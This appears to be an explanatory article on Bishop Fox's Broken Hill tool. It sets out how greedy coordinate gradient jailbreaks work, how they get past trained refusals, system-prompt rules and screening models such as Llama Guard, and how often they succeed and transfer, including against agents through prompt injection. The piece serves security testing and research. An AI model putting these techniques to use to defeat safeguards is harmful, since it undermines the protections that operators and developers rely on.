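# Broken Hill: Bishop Fox's tool for automated jailbreaks of language models

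## What Broken Hill is and how its attack works

Broken Hill is an open-source command-line tool for making jailbreaks, which are messages that get a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to break restrictions set by its developer or operator. Ben Lincoln, a managing principal at the security firm Bishop Fox, wrote the tool, and the firm announced it on its blog on 24 September 2024. Bishop Fox does penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with the client's permission to find weak points before someone else does. Lincoln tested networks and web applications for years before turning to language models.

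Broken Hill uses an attack that predates it, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. On its GitHub page, Bishop Fox calls Broken Hill a "productionized" GCG tool. According to Bishop Fox's version history, the program inherited code from the demonstration that Zou, Wang and colleagues had released. Lincoln mostly added what was needed to turn a research demonstration into something a consultant can use on a job. According to *Broken Hill*, Cyber Security News' summary of the launch, the goal is for the tool to become the "sqlmap of LLM testing". Sqlmap is a free program that automates a common attack on databases and handles ordinary cases with little help from the user.

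Gray Swan (2024), a company whose founding team includes some of GCG's inventors, released its own compact version of GCG, nanoGCG, two months before Broken Hill, as a package for Python programmers to build on. Broken Hill is meant for a slightly different audience. Bishop Fox's product page, *Broken Hill*, lists security teams, researchers and developers who want to test a model's robustness, and organisations looking for vulnerabilities in their own AI systems.

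### Three kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is anything meant to restrict a model's behaviour. A tester attacking a chatbot may face three kinds, and GCG affects each differently.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself. Kolter (2023), one of GCG's inventors, outlines how developers add them in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Developers first train a model to predict the next word on a huge amount of internet text, including harmful material. They then train it further on chosen examples, some of which pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal as the correct answer. From these examples, the model learns to decline harmful requests in general. Kolter objects that the second stage doesn't remove the harmful knowledge and that the developers have only "plastered over it".

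Other rules come from the system prompt, the instructions that an application's operator gives the model before the user's message. Lincoln's colleague Derek Rush built a practice exercise around a chatbot that plays a music-shop employee and has to protect a secret. No developer trained the model to protect that secret. The rule exists only in the system prompt, so it would not apply to the same model with a different system prompt.

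Separate filters run outside the model. In *Exploring Large Language Models*, Rush describes a chain of them for the music shop. A pattern check accepts messages of 10 to 512 characters, with only letters, digits and a little punctuation. One screening model checks whether the message looks malicious, and another checks whether a customer would plausibly ask it. After the shop employee answers, a third screening model checks whether the answer is fit for a customer, and finally ordinary code is meant to catch the word "secret". The small screening models were bad at giving only the true-or-false verdict Rush asked for, so the program reads just the first few characters of each verdict and treats anything else as a failure. Commercial deployments have similar layers. In *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source*, Robert Lemos reports that, according to Rush, several of Bishop Fox's clients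 use ready-made screening models such as Llama Guard.

Trained refusals and system-prompt rules both work by making certain replies from the main model improbable, so a search that raises the probability of those replies can target either. Bishop Fox's *Broken Hill documentation* has separate worked examples for the two cases, and Bishop Fox's *Model notes*, a record of the developers' own tests, covers them separately for each model.

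The basic attack does not account for filters. The strings that GCG produces tend to look like garbled text, and Turbal, Metevier and colleagues write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) that existing defences detect them easily. But a screening model is also a language model, so an attacker who has a copy can run the search against it. Kolter's team did this to Llama Guard on the day Meta announced it, and found a string that made the filter classify a clearly dangerous request as safe. Rush told Lemos that Broken Hill also works when a client has screening models in place, though this is the vendor's own account and includes no success rate.

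### What the search tries to achieve

GCG starts with a request that the model would refuse. It leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, which are the words, parts of words and symbols that a language model processes as single units. This string is called the adversarial content, or a suffix when it is at the end of the message. It starts as padding, such as a row of exclamation marks, and the search then changes it one token at a time.

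Before the model receives the user's message, the application wraps it in a chat template, the exact format with special markers that the model expects for a conversation, and puts the system prompt in front. GCG works on this whole conversation but may alter only the suffix.

A search needs a score to measure whether a change has helped. Zou and colleagues rejected the obvious choice, the probability that the model writes out the full forbidden answer, for two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, and the attacker would have to pick one, which the model might be unlikely to give anyway. A score tied to one answer is also useless for finding a suffix that works on many different requests.

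The attacker instead specifies only the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, in the expectation that a model that has begun to comply will continue. Kolter told his audience that this works much better than inserting a fake agreement into the conversation, which he explained by saying that the model hasn't produced the fake agreement itself. The restatement matters because, if the target were only "Sure", the search could find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would agree to that instead of the original request.

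The score itself, the loss, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of this opening. Write x for the wrapped conversation with the current suffix in it, and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the opening. Then

L(x) = −ln p(t₁ | x) − ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − ln p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each term is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. The attacker can compute these probabilities without having the model generate anything, by feeding in the conversation with the opening attached and reading them off. If the model were certain to begin with the chosen opening, every probability would be 1 and the loss would be 0, and the loss rises as the opening becomes less likely.

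In an example with invented numbers, a museum has told its chatbot never to tell jokes, and a tester wants one. The target opening has two tokens, "Certainly" and "here". With the padding still in place, the model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.1, and "here" a probability of 0.5 when it follows "Certainly". The loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or 2.30 + 0.69, about 3.00. The search then swaps one token of the suffix, and the two probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.6. The loss falls to 0.92 + 0.51, about 1.43, and the chance that the reply starts with "Certainly here" rises from 5% to 24%.

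The loss covers only the opening of the model's response, so it doesn't measure whether a joke follows. A model can begin agreeably and then decline or produce nonsense. A low loss is therefore a reason to check what the model actually writes, but it can't replace that check.

### How the search finds better tokens

The simplest way to improve the suffix would be to try every possible single-token swap and keep the best. A model like Llama has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues of their work. A ten-token suffix therefore has some 320,000 possible swaps, and each of the search's many steps would need a separate run of the model for every swap.

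This is where the gradient comes in. A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as one nudges each part of the input. Inside the model, a token is in effect a long list of zeros with a single one in it, marking its place in the vocabulary. A single backward calculation through the model gives, for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of what would happen to the loss if that position contained a little more of that token. If g(v) is the entry for token v at some position, then swapping the current token u for v should give

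new loss ≈ old loss + g(v) − g(u)

So the tokens with the most negative entries are the most promising. One calculation has ranked all 320,000 swaps.

The gradient is a good guide to the effect of tiny changes, such as making a pixel in an image very slightly redder. But tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only swap one for another, and the gradient's estimate for such a big jump may be badly off. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues warn against trusting the approximation "too much". GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on them to measure their real loss.

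Back in the museum, say the gradient puts three swaps at the top of its ranking. The starting loss is 3.00.

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Probabilities when tested | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.08 and 0.5 | 3.22 |
| B | 2.1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.43 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 2.30 |

A program that relied on the gradient alone would choose swap A and end up further from its goal than it began. Testing all three swaps shows that B, which the gradient ranked second, is the best by a wide margin. The ranking was still useful because it cut hundreds of thousands of candidates down to a few that the program had time to test.

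The full loop goes like this:

1. Compute the loss of the current suffix, and the gradient for every position in it.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens that the gradient ranks as most promising.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists together, and measure the actual loss of each by running the model.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest measured loss, and start again from the new suffix.

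The method is greedy because it takes the best sampled swap each round without planning ahead, and it works by coordinates because it changes only one position per round. The published algorithm does not compare that swap with the current suffix, so if every sampled swap would raise the loss, it still makes the one that raises it least. Because the sampling is random, two runs from the same starting point can end in quite different strings.

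Little of this was new in 2023. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to shortlist tokens and then tested them, but it picked one position in advance and tried replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues call the difference seemingly minor and were surprised by its effect. With the same number of tests per round, GCG made the Vicuna model reproduce 88% of a set of exact target strings, against 25% for AutoPrompt. Some other methods search the continuous space of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens, and look for real tokens only at the end. Kolter objects that the ideal point in that space almost never corresponds to any token, so an attacker can't type it into a prompt.

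Testing the candidates takes up most of the computing time, and a search can stall without finding a working jailbreak. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the attack succeeded less often on larger models.

The same loop can search for one suffix that works for many requests. The program sums the losses for several requests, each with its own compliant opening, and likewise sums the gradients before it draws up the shortlists. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed losses over several models, hoping that a suffix that worked on all of them would also work on a model not used in the search. Such success on a new model is called transfer.

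### Why the attack needs the model's weights

The loop needs the exact probability of tokens the attacker has chosen, including tokens the model would hardly ever write, and it needs the gradient. A chat window provides neither. Calculating the gradient means working backwards through the whole model, which requires the weights, the numbers set by training. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) calls complete access to the weights, and therefore to gradients, "white-box" access. An attacker who sees only the replies has black-box access.

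Broken Hill also has this requirement. According to its documentation, users need a local copy of the model to run the tool. Press coverage has been less precise. Cyber Security News wrote that GCG lets testers get around the limits on virtually any language model with a chat interface, and Lemos introduced the tool in nearly the same words. Testers can send the finished message through a chat interface, but they can't use one to generate it. Lemos later explains correctly that the tool works on a locally hosted model and that the tester sends the results to other instances of that model.

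Bishop Fox says Broken Hill generates messages to send to "another instance of the same LLM" to make that instance disobey its training or its system prompt. Suppose a company builds a customer-service bot on a model whose weights anyone can download. The tester identifies the model, downloads it, runs the search on their own machine, and sends the finished message to the company's bot. The company sees none of the enormous number of model runs that the search requires.

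The product page's claim that these messages "will cause" the other instance to disobey is too strong. The search lowers the loss for one particular wrapped conversation on the tester's copy of the model. The result carries over reliably only to the extent that the company uses the same weights, chat template and system prompt. Testers often have to guess the system prompt, and a company that has trained the model further on its own data has changed its weights.

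If the client's product runs on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, Broken Hill cannot attack it directly. The tester can still generate a suffix on an open model and paste it into the closed one. Kolter said his team did nothing more than this to get from open models to ChatGPT, and that it works "sometimes". When it fails, the tester sees only a refusal, without a loss to measure how close the attempt came or a gradient to help choose which token to change next.

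## Which models it supports and what its documentation records

Broken Hill "supporting" a model could mean that the program can load the model, that the developers have tested the program on it, or that they have used the program to defeat its restrictions. Bishop Fox's *Model notes* covers more than two dozen families of chat models, and the developers report a defeat of some kind for seven of them. Because these are a vendor's notes on its own tool, they are good evidence of what the developers tried but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

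### Loading, testing and defeating a model

Broken Hill can load some models that may not be useful for testing jailbreaks. The public versions of GPT-2, BART and OPT, for example, have had no training for conversation, so they have no trained refusals to defeat. Bishop Fox supports them in case a tester finds a version that someone else has trained to chat. The original Llama loads too, but the developers couldn't find the correct conversation format for it. They tried three likely templates, got the sort of output that a wrong template produces, and concluded that it's "unclear how useful the results are".

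Broken Hill has a template for one small variant of MPT, a model family from Databricks, but can't attack it. To compute its gradient, GCG has to feed the model the lists of numbers that represent tokens internally, but the variant's code accepts only whole tokens. Broken Hill also can't attack models based on T5, because it doesn't support their architecture.

For most model families, the notes name the specific versions the developers ran, which matters because restrictions can differ between versions. Among the StableLM models, only the larger ones have built-in restrictions on controversial topics. Getting a smaller one to discuss something dangerous isn't a jailbreak, because it would have done so anyway. Intel's Neural Chat and an "uncensored" version of Guanaco also lack these restrictions.

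For the main families of chat models, the developers recorded whether the model has trained refusals, whether it generally follows rules in a system prompt, and whether Broken Hill can defeat each. "TBD" means "to be determined".

| Family | Has trained refusals | Tool defeats them | Follows system-prompt rules | Tool defeats them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Phi-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma, Gemma 2 | Yes | TBD | Yes | Yes |
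| Qwen, Qwen 2 | Yes | TBD | Yes | Yes |
| TinyLlama | Yes | TBD | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2, Llama 3 | Yes | TBD | TBD | TBD |
| Falcon, FalconMamba | Yes | TBD | TBD | TBD |
| Vicuna, StableVicuna, Guanaco | Yes | TBD | TBD | TBD |
| MPT | Yes | TBD | TBD | TBD |
| Mistral, GLM-4, Orca-2 | TBD | TBD | TBD | TBD |
| RedPajama-INCITE, SmolLM, SOLAR | TBD | TBD | TBD | TBD |

A "TBD" doesn't mean that an attack failed, but neither "defeats" column contains a "No". A reader therefore can't tell whether the developers never attacked a model or attacked it without success.

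The developers report that Broken Hill can defeat system-prompt rules in every model they found to follow them. More than a dozen families have trained refusals, but the developers report defeating those only in Phi-2 and Phi-3, both from Microsoft. Trained refusals may be harder to break, or the developers, who test clients' applications for a living, may have started with system prompts and never finished the rest. Gemma, Qwen and TinyLlama give some support to the first explanation, though not enough to settle the matter, because the developers clearly had the attack working on those models and still left the question of trained refusals open. They also remark that Gemma is "strongly conditioned" to avoid certain topics, and promise to discuss it separately.

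A "Yes" means only that the tool can generate adversarial content that works, so a single success would justify it. The notes don't give a success rate or the number of attempts.

Phi-3 has the fullest record. The developers tried messages generated by Broken Hill on five versions of Phi-3 in Ollama, a separate program for running models on one's own computer. Some of these versions store the model's weights less precisely to save memory, so they differ slightly from the model that the tool attacked. This tests Bishop Fox's promise, on its product page, that the messages will work on another instance of the same model. Here too, the developers list the versions but not how often the messages worked.

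Broken Hill can also load two versions of the screening model Llama Guard. The notes don't record a defeat of either.

### Why the chat template matters

Because GCG tunes its suffix to one exact conversation, a tester has to reproduce the template the client's application uses. Broken Hill gets many of its templates from fschat, an open-source library, and several of these were wrong. In the version the developers last checked, fschat's Gemma template added an extra end-of-turn marker. The SOLAR template left out the header that introduces the system prompt. The Llama 2 template left out the marker that opens the conversation and put a stray one at the end.

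Bishop Fox wrote its own versions of these templates, and the tool has used them by default since version 0.34. Its Llama 2 template still has the stray marker at the end, and the developers describe it only as "less wrong". Fixing it completely seemed to require changes to fschat, so Broken Hill shows a warning whenever a tester uses either version of the Llama 2 template.

The template can also be wrong. If the tester doesn't name one, fschat tries to guess it from the model's files. In *All command-line options*, the reference guide to the tool's settings, Bishop Fox warns that the guesses are "not very good". When fschat doesn't recognise a model, it uses a default template that begins with a long conversation about ideas for a 10-year-old's birthday party. The search would then look for a suffix that works after that conversation, which the client's chatbot won't have had.

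Bishop Fox expects adversarial content made with the wrong template to fail outside the tool. A wrong template can also make a model look weaker than it is. Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ChatBug* on Llama 2, which they chose for its strong trained refusals. An automated attack called GPTFuzzer succeeded 9.0% of the time with the correct template and 99.2% of the time without it. GCG also did significantly better when they exploited the template this way.

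Leaving out the whole template is a much bigger change than adding one stray marker, so these figures don't show how much harm fschat's errors did. They do show that a jailbreak on the tester's own machine may succeed more because of the template than because of the suffix. The tester could then report a weakness that the client's system doesn't have. Before an attack starts, Broken Hill compares its template with the one supplied with the model and warns the tester if they differ significantly.

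### Turning a demonstration into a tool

Broken Hill checks automatically whether an attack worked, so a consultant can leave a search running overnight without reading each reply. In each round, it has the model write a short reply to the new suffix and checks that reply against a list of rules. If the reply passes, the program generates a longer one for the tester to read.

The rules can misclassify replies. In one scenario from Bishop Fox's *All command-line options*, the search happens to add the word "Deutsch" to the suffix. The model takes this as a request to answer in German, and refuses in German. The rules don't detect the refusal, so they count it as a success. Testers can prevent this error by barring the names of languages from the search, but they still have to read the replies before reporting a jailbreak.

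A suffix may also work by luck, because a model that picks its words partly at random may comply once and refuse the next time. Broken Hill can try each suffix on several randomised copies of the model. Bishop Fox reasons that a suffix that works in only one of four trials is unlikely to work on someone else's system.

GCG can accept a swap that makes the suffix worse, so a search can find a working suffix and then lose it. With the rollback feature on, Broken Hill returns to the earlier suffix whenever the number of detected jailbreaks falls. It can also roll back whenever the loss rises, but the developers advise against this because they don't consider the loss a good direct indicator of the attack's strength.

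A bug once stopped rollback from rolling anything back, but the developers fixed it. They also published a walkthrough that compares rollback with a few other configurations on Phi-3. The Phi-3 family has the best results in the notes, but the developers also spent extra effort on it, so its results may not be typical of other models.

Since version 0.34, Broken Hill has saved its progress after every round. Before that, a tester whose run had stopped could only start a new search from the last suffix. The saved file now includes the state of every random number generator, so a resumed run should end with exactly the same result as an uninterrupted one. Bishop Fox warns that lost work could take "hours or days to regenerate".

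Before the first public release, Bishop Fox temporarily removed most of its older saved output because very early versions of the tool had produced it with commands that no longer worked. It wanted to avoid confusion about reproducibility, but the removal left outsiders with less output to check.

Some of the work by Lincoln's team went into details that the code they inherited didn't really explain. For example, a model's output at each position is its prediction of the *next* token, so the program has to read the output one position before the target reply's first word to find that word's probability. If it reads the output at the word's own position, the attack fails. The team included an option that leaves out this shift so that users can see the failure.

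Another change is that Broken Hill keeps the suffix as tokens between rounds. The original code converted it to text and back every round. Because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way, the suffix could come back with different tokens, or a different number of them. Keeping the tokens makes the search steadier but doesn't remove the problem entirely. A tester who pastes the finished text into a client's chat window can't control how that system splits it, and the split may not match the tokens that the search chose.

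A bug in a related part of the code could make Broken Hill misidentify where the target reply begins in the full list of tokens. This could happen when the same text appeared twice, for instance when the target reply was a message from the system prompt. A tester may well choose such a target when trying to get a chatbot to reveal its secret instructions. Version 0.34 fixed the bug.

Other features exist because the output ends up in a report for a client. Testers can keep profanity and slurs out of the suffix to make the report more presentable. This can also save time, since some applications ignore messages that contain offensive words, and a suffix with such words would never reach the model.

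### The number-format fault

Of everything Broken Hill inherited from the original GCG demonstration, loading the model's weights in a 16-bit format called float16 caused the most problems. This format makes sense on graphics cards that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing, because the weights take up half as much memory as they would in the more precise 32-bit format, and the results are generally comparable.

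The choice of float16 made Broken Hill dramatically slower on some ordinary processors. Transformers, the software library that Broken Hill uses to load and run models, accepts float16 on these processors without warning of the slowdown. A tester would see each round take hours and might reasonably conclude that GCG was too demanding for the machine.

Version 0.34 switched to bfloat16 on ordinary processors. This is another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. The developers tentatively estimated that the change made the tool about 20 to 500 times faster, depending on the model and processor. They gave times for four tests on their own machine, each with only two rounds of the search.

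| Time before the change | Time after | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 4 hours | 2.5 minutes | 100 times |
| Over 6 hours | A little over 6 minutes | 60 times |
| Almost 10 hours | A little over 20 minutes | 30 times |
| Over 25 hours | A little over 3 minutes | 500 times |

A real search needs many more than two rounds. At the pace of the last of these tests, 100 rounds would have taken about 52 days before the change and just over two and a half hours after it.

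The fault also corrupted results. On ordinary processors, GPT-NeoX and the models derived from it almost always produced only the marker that ends a text. Switching to bfloat16 fixed this too. Any earlier test of those models on such a machine would have been worthless as evidence about their guardrails.

On Intel processors or under Windows, a tester may need to switch from the new default to the 32-bit format to get a reasonable speed, though this takes twice the memory. Broken Hill works best on Linux. Bishop Fox has tested it on ordinary processors under macOS and Windows since version 0.34, and with CUDA graphics cards under Windows since version 0.35.

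Memory remains a serious limit. With the default settings, a graphics card with 24 GiB of memory can typically handle a small model with two billion parameters. Larger models leave less memory for testing candidate swaps in parallel, and the developers consider the number of candidates per round probably the most important factor in the attack's efficiency. A tester can partly compensate by having the program keep sampling until it finds a swap that lowers the loss. Experimental options split the work between devices, but the developers had no machine with more than one CUDA card, and they warn that the option for using several at once may crash.

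### Maintenance

Nearly all of this development took place within three months of the launch. After the big update in version 0.34, Bishop Fox added a few more model families, including FalconMamba and MiniCPM. As of April 2026, it had not updated the code since 18 December 2024, although it was still updating other tools, such as its attack-simulation framework Sliver. Bishop Fox is therefore probably not working on the many "TBD" entries.

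Broken Hill also depends on third-party libraries from late 2024. Bishop Fox fixed their exact versions because updates so often broke something, and the tool supports only Python 3.11. Fixing the versions helps it keep working on the models it was written for, but a later model may need a newer version of Transformers and a new chat template. Bishop Fox released the code under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can make these changes, but a tester who wants to attack a recent model will probably have to do some programming first.

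## What controlled experiments show about the attack's success and transfer

The published controlled experiments test GCG, not Broken Hill. They are still relevant because Broken Hill runs the same search. Bishop Fox's notes do not establish whether the tool can defeat the trained refusals of Llama 2, Vicuna or Qwen, but academic researchers have measured GCG against all three.

The exact percentages from these experiments don't apply to Broken Hill, which adds rollback, its own templates and a check on every round, any of which could raise or lower the success rate. Most of the experiments also use harmful requests, so they test the attack against trained refusals rather than system-prompt rules, where Broken Hill has its best record.

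### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues built their own test set, AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack on a string succeeds only if the model reproduces it exactly, while for an instruction the model need only make a reasonable attempt to comply. The team attacked two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about seven billion parameters.

With a separate search for each instruction, GCG got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 instructions and Llama 2 with 56. Vicuna was an easy target, since the older AutoPrompt method succeeded on 95. Zou and colleagues then searched for one suffix that worked on 25 instructions together and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Oddly, the shared suffix did much better on Llama 2 than suffixes tailored to each request, possibly because searches on a single request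 often get stuck.

The transfer tests used two suffixes made on Vicuna models and a third made on Vicuna and Guanaco models together. These were sent with 388 new requests to five closed models of the time.

| Closed model | Request alone | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
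| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, which produced the headline figures, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a longer suffix joining all three did. Zou and colleagues scored PaLM-2 even more leniently, checking eight of its replies each time and counting a success if any one complied.

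The attack succeeded far more often against GPT-3.5 than against Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that it transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, the 2023 results partly reflect a lucky choice of source model.

They also found that a longer search can hurt transfer. The loss on the source models kept falling, but success on the closed models rose for a while and then declined, apparently because the suffix had become too specialised. So a tester who plans to use a suffix on a different model can't assume the one with the lowest loss will work best.

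### Does the attack get harder on larger models?

Tan and colleagues attacked three open models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). They used AdvBench and a set of coding requests written by GPT-4o, and ran each attack ten times with different random seeds. They scored the replies with a keyword check, which counted any reply without a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" as a success, and with GPT-4o, which judged whether the reply was harmful.

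| Model | AdvBench, keyword check | AdvBench, GPT-4o judge | Coding, keyword check | Coding, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | – | 4.0% | – | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues report that the attack succeeds less often on larger models, that the keyword check overstates its success, and that it works better with coding requests than with AdvBench's.

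Model size may not be the cause of the steep drop. The models come from three different developers, and GPT-OSS, unlike the other two, reasons at length before it answers. Tan and colleagues also ran only about 20,000 candidate tests per attack, while GCG's usual settings allow 256,000. The smaller search probably lowers the success rate most on the most resistant model. They attribute the drop to a larger model's more complex loss, which gives the search more places to get stuck, but the experiment can't separate that effect from better safety training.

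Models of the same size can differ just as much. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open models of about seven billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The suffixes succeeded on 11% of requests with DeepSeek's model, 40% with Llama 2, 45% with Qwen2.5, 91% with Vicuna and 94% with Mistral.

The finding on coding requests holds for the two larger models, but on the smallest the difference is within the noise. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model that checks its own answers for harm does so less reliably with code. Nobody matched the two sets of requests for severity, so it's also possible that the coding requests were milder.

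### How the judge changes the success rate

Tan and colleagues' keyword check added about 30 percentage points to the attack success rates on AdvBench for the two smaller models. A reply can contain no stock refusal phrases and still be evasive, off topic or nonsensical. The check was useless for GPT-OSS because the model's reasoning rarely contains those phrases, even when it isn't complying.

Using a language model as the judge helps, but different judge models can give different results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two widely used judge models on more than five million replies. The success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular target models. A comparison between two target models can therefore be wrong because the judge more readily counts attacks on one of them as successful.

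Small technical choices also affect the attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 with several sensible combinations of chat template, number format and rules for which tokens the search may use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and without a system prompt it was 47%. In another test, on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible space in the target reply lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points. Broken Hill's developers dealt with faults of this kind, so a low success rate from any GCG program may be due to a bug rather than a robust model.

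Beyer and colleagues also distinguish between testing one finished suffix and testing a suffix at every round, where a single success is enough for the attack to count as successful. The second approach gives the judge hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Broken Hill's automatic count of jailbreaks is generous because the program checks every round and uses a list of rules to identify jailbreaks.

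Sampling error also makes these success rates uncertain. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate of 42% to 58%. By the same method, the 56 successes in 100 that Zou and colleagues got on Llama 2 give a range of about 46% to 66%.

These problems help explain why published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 vary so widely, and none of them is definitive. Zou and colleagues got 56%, Eddoubi and colleagues got 40%, and *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports only 9%.

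Some of the variation comes from the search itself. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used one small Gemma 2 model to make 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request. Most also worked on at least a few other requests, but their strength varied widely. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and the run after a strong suffix may produce a much weaker one.

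### Transfer since 2023

In newer experiments, suffixes transferred much less consistently than the 2023 headlines suggested, even among open models. Eddoubi and colleagues moved suffixes between five models. No suffix made on another model worked on Llama 2, at most 5% worked on Qwen2.5, and 52% to 73% worked on Vicuna. These figures count an attack as successful if the adversarial text worked at either the start or the end of the message. Only 15% to 25% worked on Vicuna with the text at the end, where the search had put it.

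*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports very low transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2. The best predictor of transfer in its analysis was how far a suffix pushed the source model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusing. That fits the idea that some suffixes exploit something many models share and others a quirk of one model.

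*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* reports transfer rates of 17% on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5. These rates are at most half of what Zou and colleagues achieved with single suffixes on the same closed models in 2023. OpenAI may have changed the models between the two studies, and the suffixes came from a different search.

Three papers from 2026 report figures for more recent closed models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack with the transfer version of GCG. In *TrapSuffix*, a paper about a defence, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a variant of suffix attack designed to transfer well, with three open models as sources.

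In the third paper, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG for a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. They made the adversarial content on a small, four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their simulated workplace checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending a particular email, so the success rates don't depend on a judge's reading of a reply.

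| Closed model | Source | What the attacker wanted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Lian and colleagues | Harmful answer | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | Lian and colleagues | Harmful answer | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Du and colleagues | Harmful answer | 3% to 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Du and colleagues | Harmful answer | 1% to 22% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hofer and colleagues | Unauthorised action | Under 2% |
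| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hofer and colleagues | Unauthorised action | 1.9% to 7.7% |

All the other established attacks that Lian and colleagues tried on GPT-5 also scored 0%, so GCG's score doesn't show a weakness specific to GCG. They accessed the closed models through a commercial platform with its own content filter, and in many of their tests the filter blocked an answer that the model had already begun, so the GPT-5 result reflects both the model and the filter.

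The low transfer rates in Hofer and colleagues' test are more informative, because the researchers transferred only content from tasks where the attack had worked on the source model. On that model, content made for one task succeeded 61% of the time, and content made for many tasks succeeded 48% of the time. Between 22% and 36% of attempts still worked on three much larger Qwen models, but almost none worked on models outside the Qwen family. Success fell only gradually from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 235-billion-parameter ones, so size made less difference in this test than model family.

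There is little evidence on current closed models. Hofer and colleagues' transfer test used just 20 combinations of tasks, and the other two papers don't isolate plain GCG on a bare model. All the closed models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The available evidence suggests that a suffix made on an open model will probably fail when pasted into a leading closed one. Broken Hill's main use, attacking a copy of the client's own model, doesn't depend on this kind of transfer.

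### Computing cost

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) report in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that attacks of this kind typically take more than 100,000 model calls. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG at its usual settings takes 256,000 forward runs of the model and 500 gradient calculations for a single request.

How long GCG takes depends heavily on the target. On one data-centre graphics card, Geisler and colleagues' runs succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of requests within a minute, or roughly 18 rounds, as judged by the lenient keyword check. Hofer and colleagues, using a newer card, needed about an hour and a half for each injection made for a single task and almost 22 hours for one meant to work across many tasks. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG often succeeds long before it reaches its usual number of rounds, so counting the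 full run overstates the computation it needs.

It isn't clear that the gradient always helps. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG that proposed swaps at random and tested them as usual. It succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the version with gradients. They tried this on only one model and two of their four simulated settings, so it doesn't overturn the 2023 comparisons. The random version still needs the exact loss for every candidate, so it can't run through a chat window either.

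### Why the output is easy to detect

GCG's strings look garbled because the search picks tokens only for their effect on the loss. A filter can detect such gibberish without understanding the attack. It runs the incoming message through a language model and calculates the perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. For a message of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)] )

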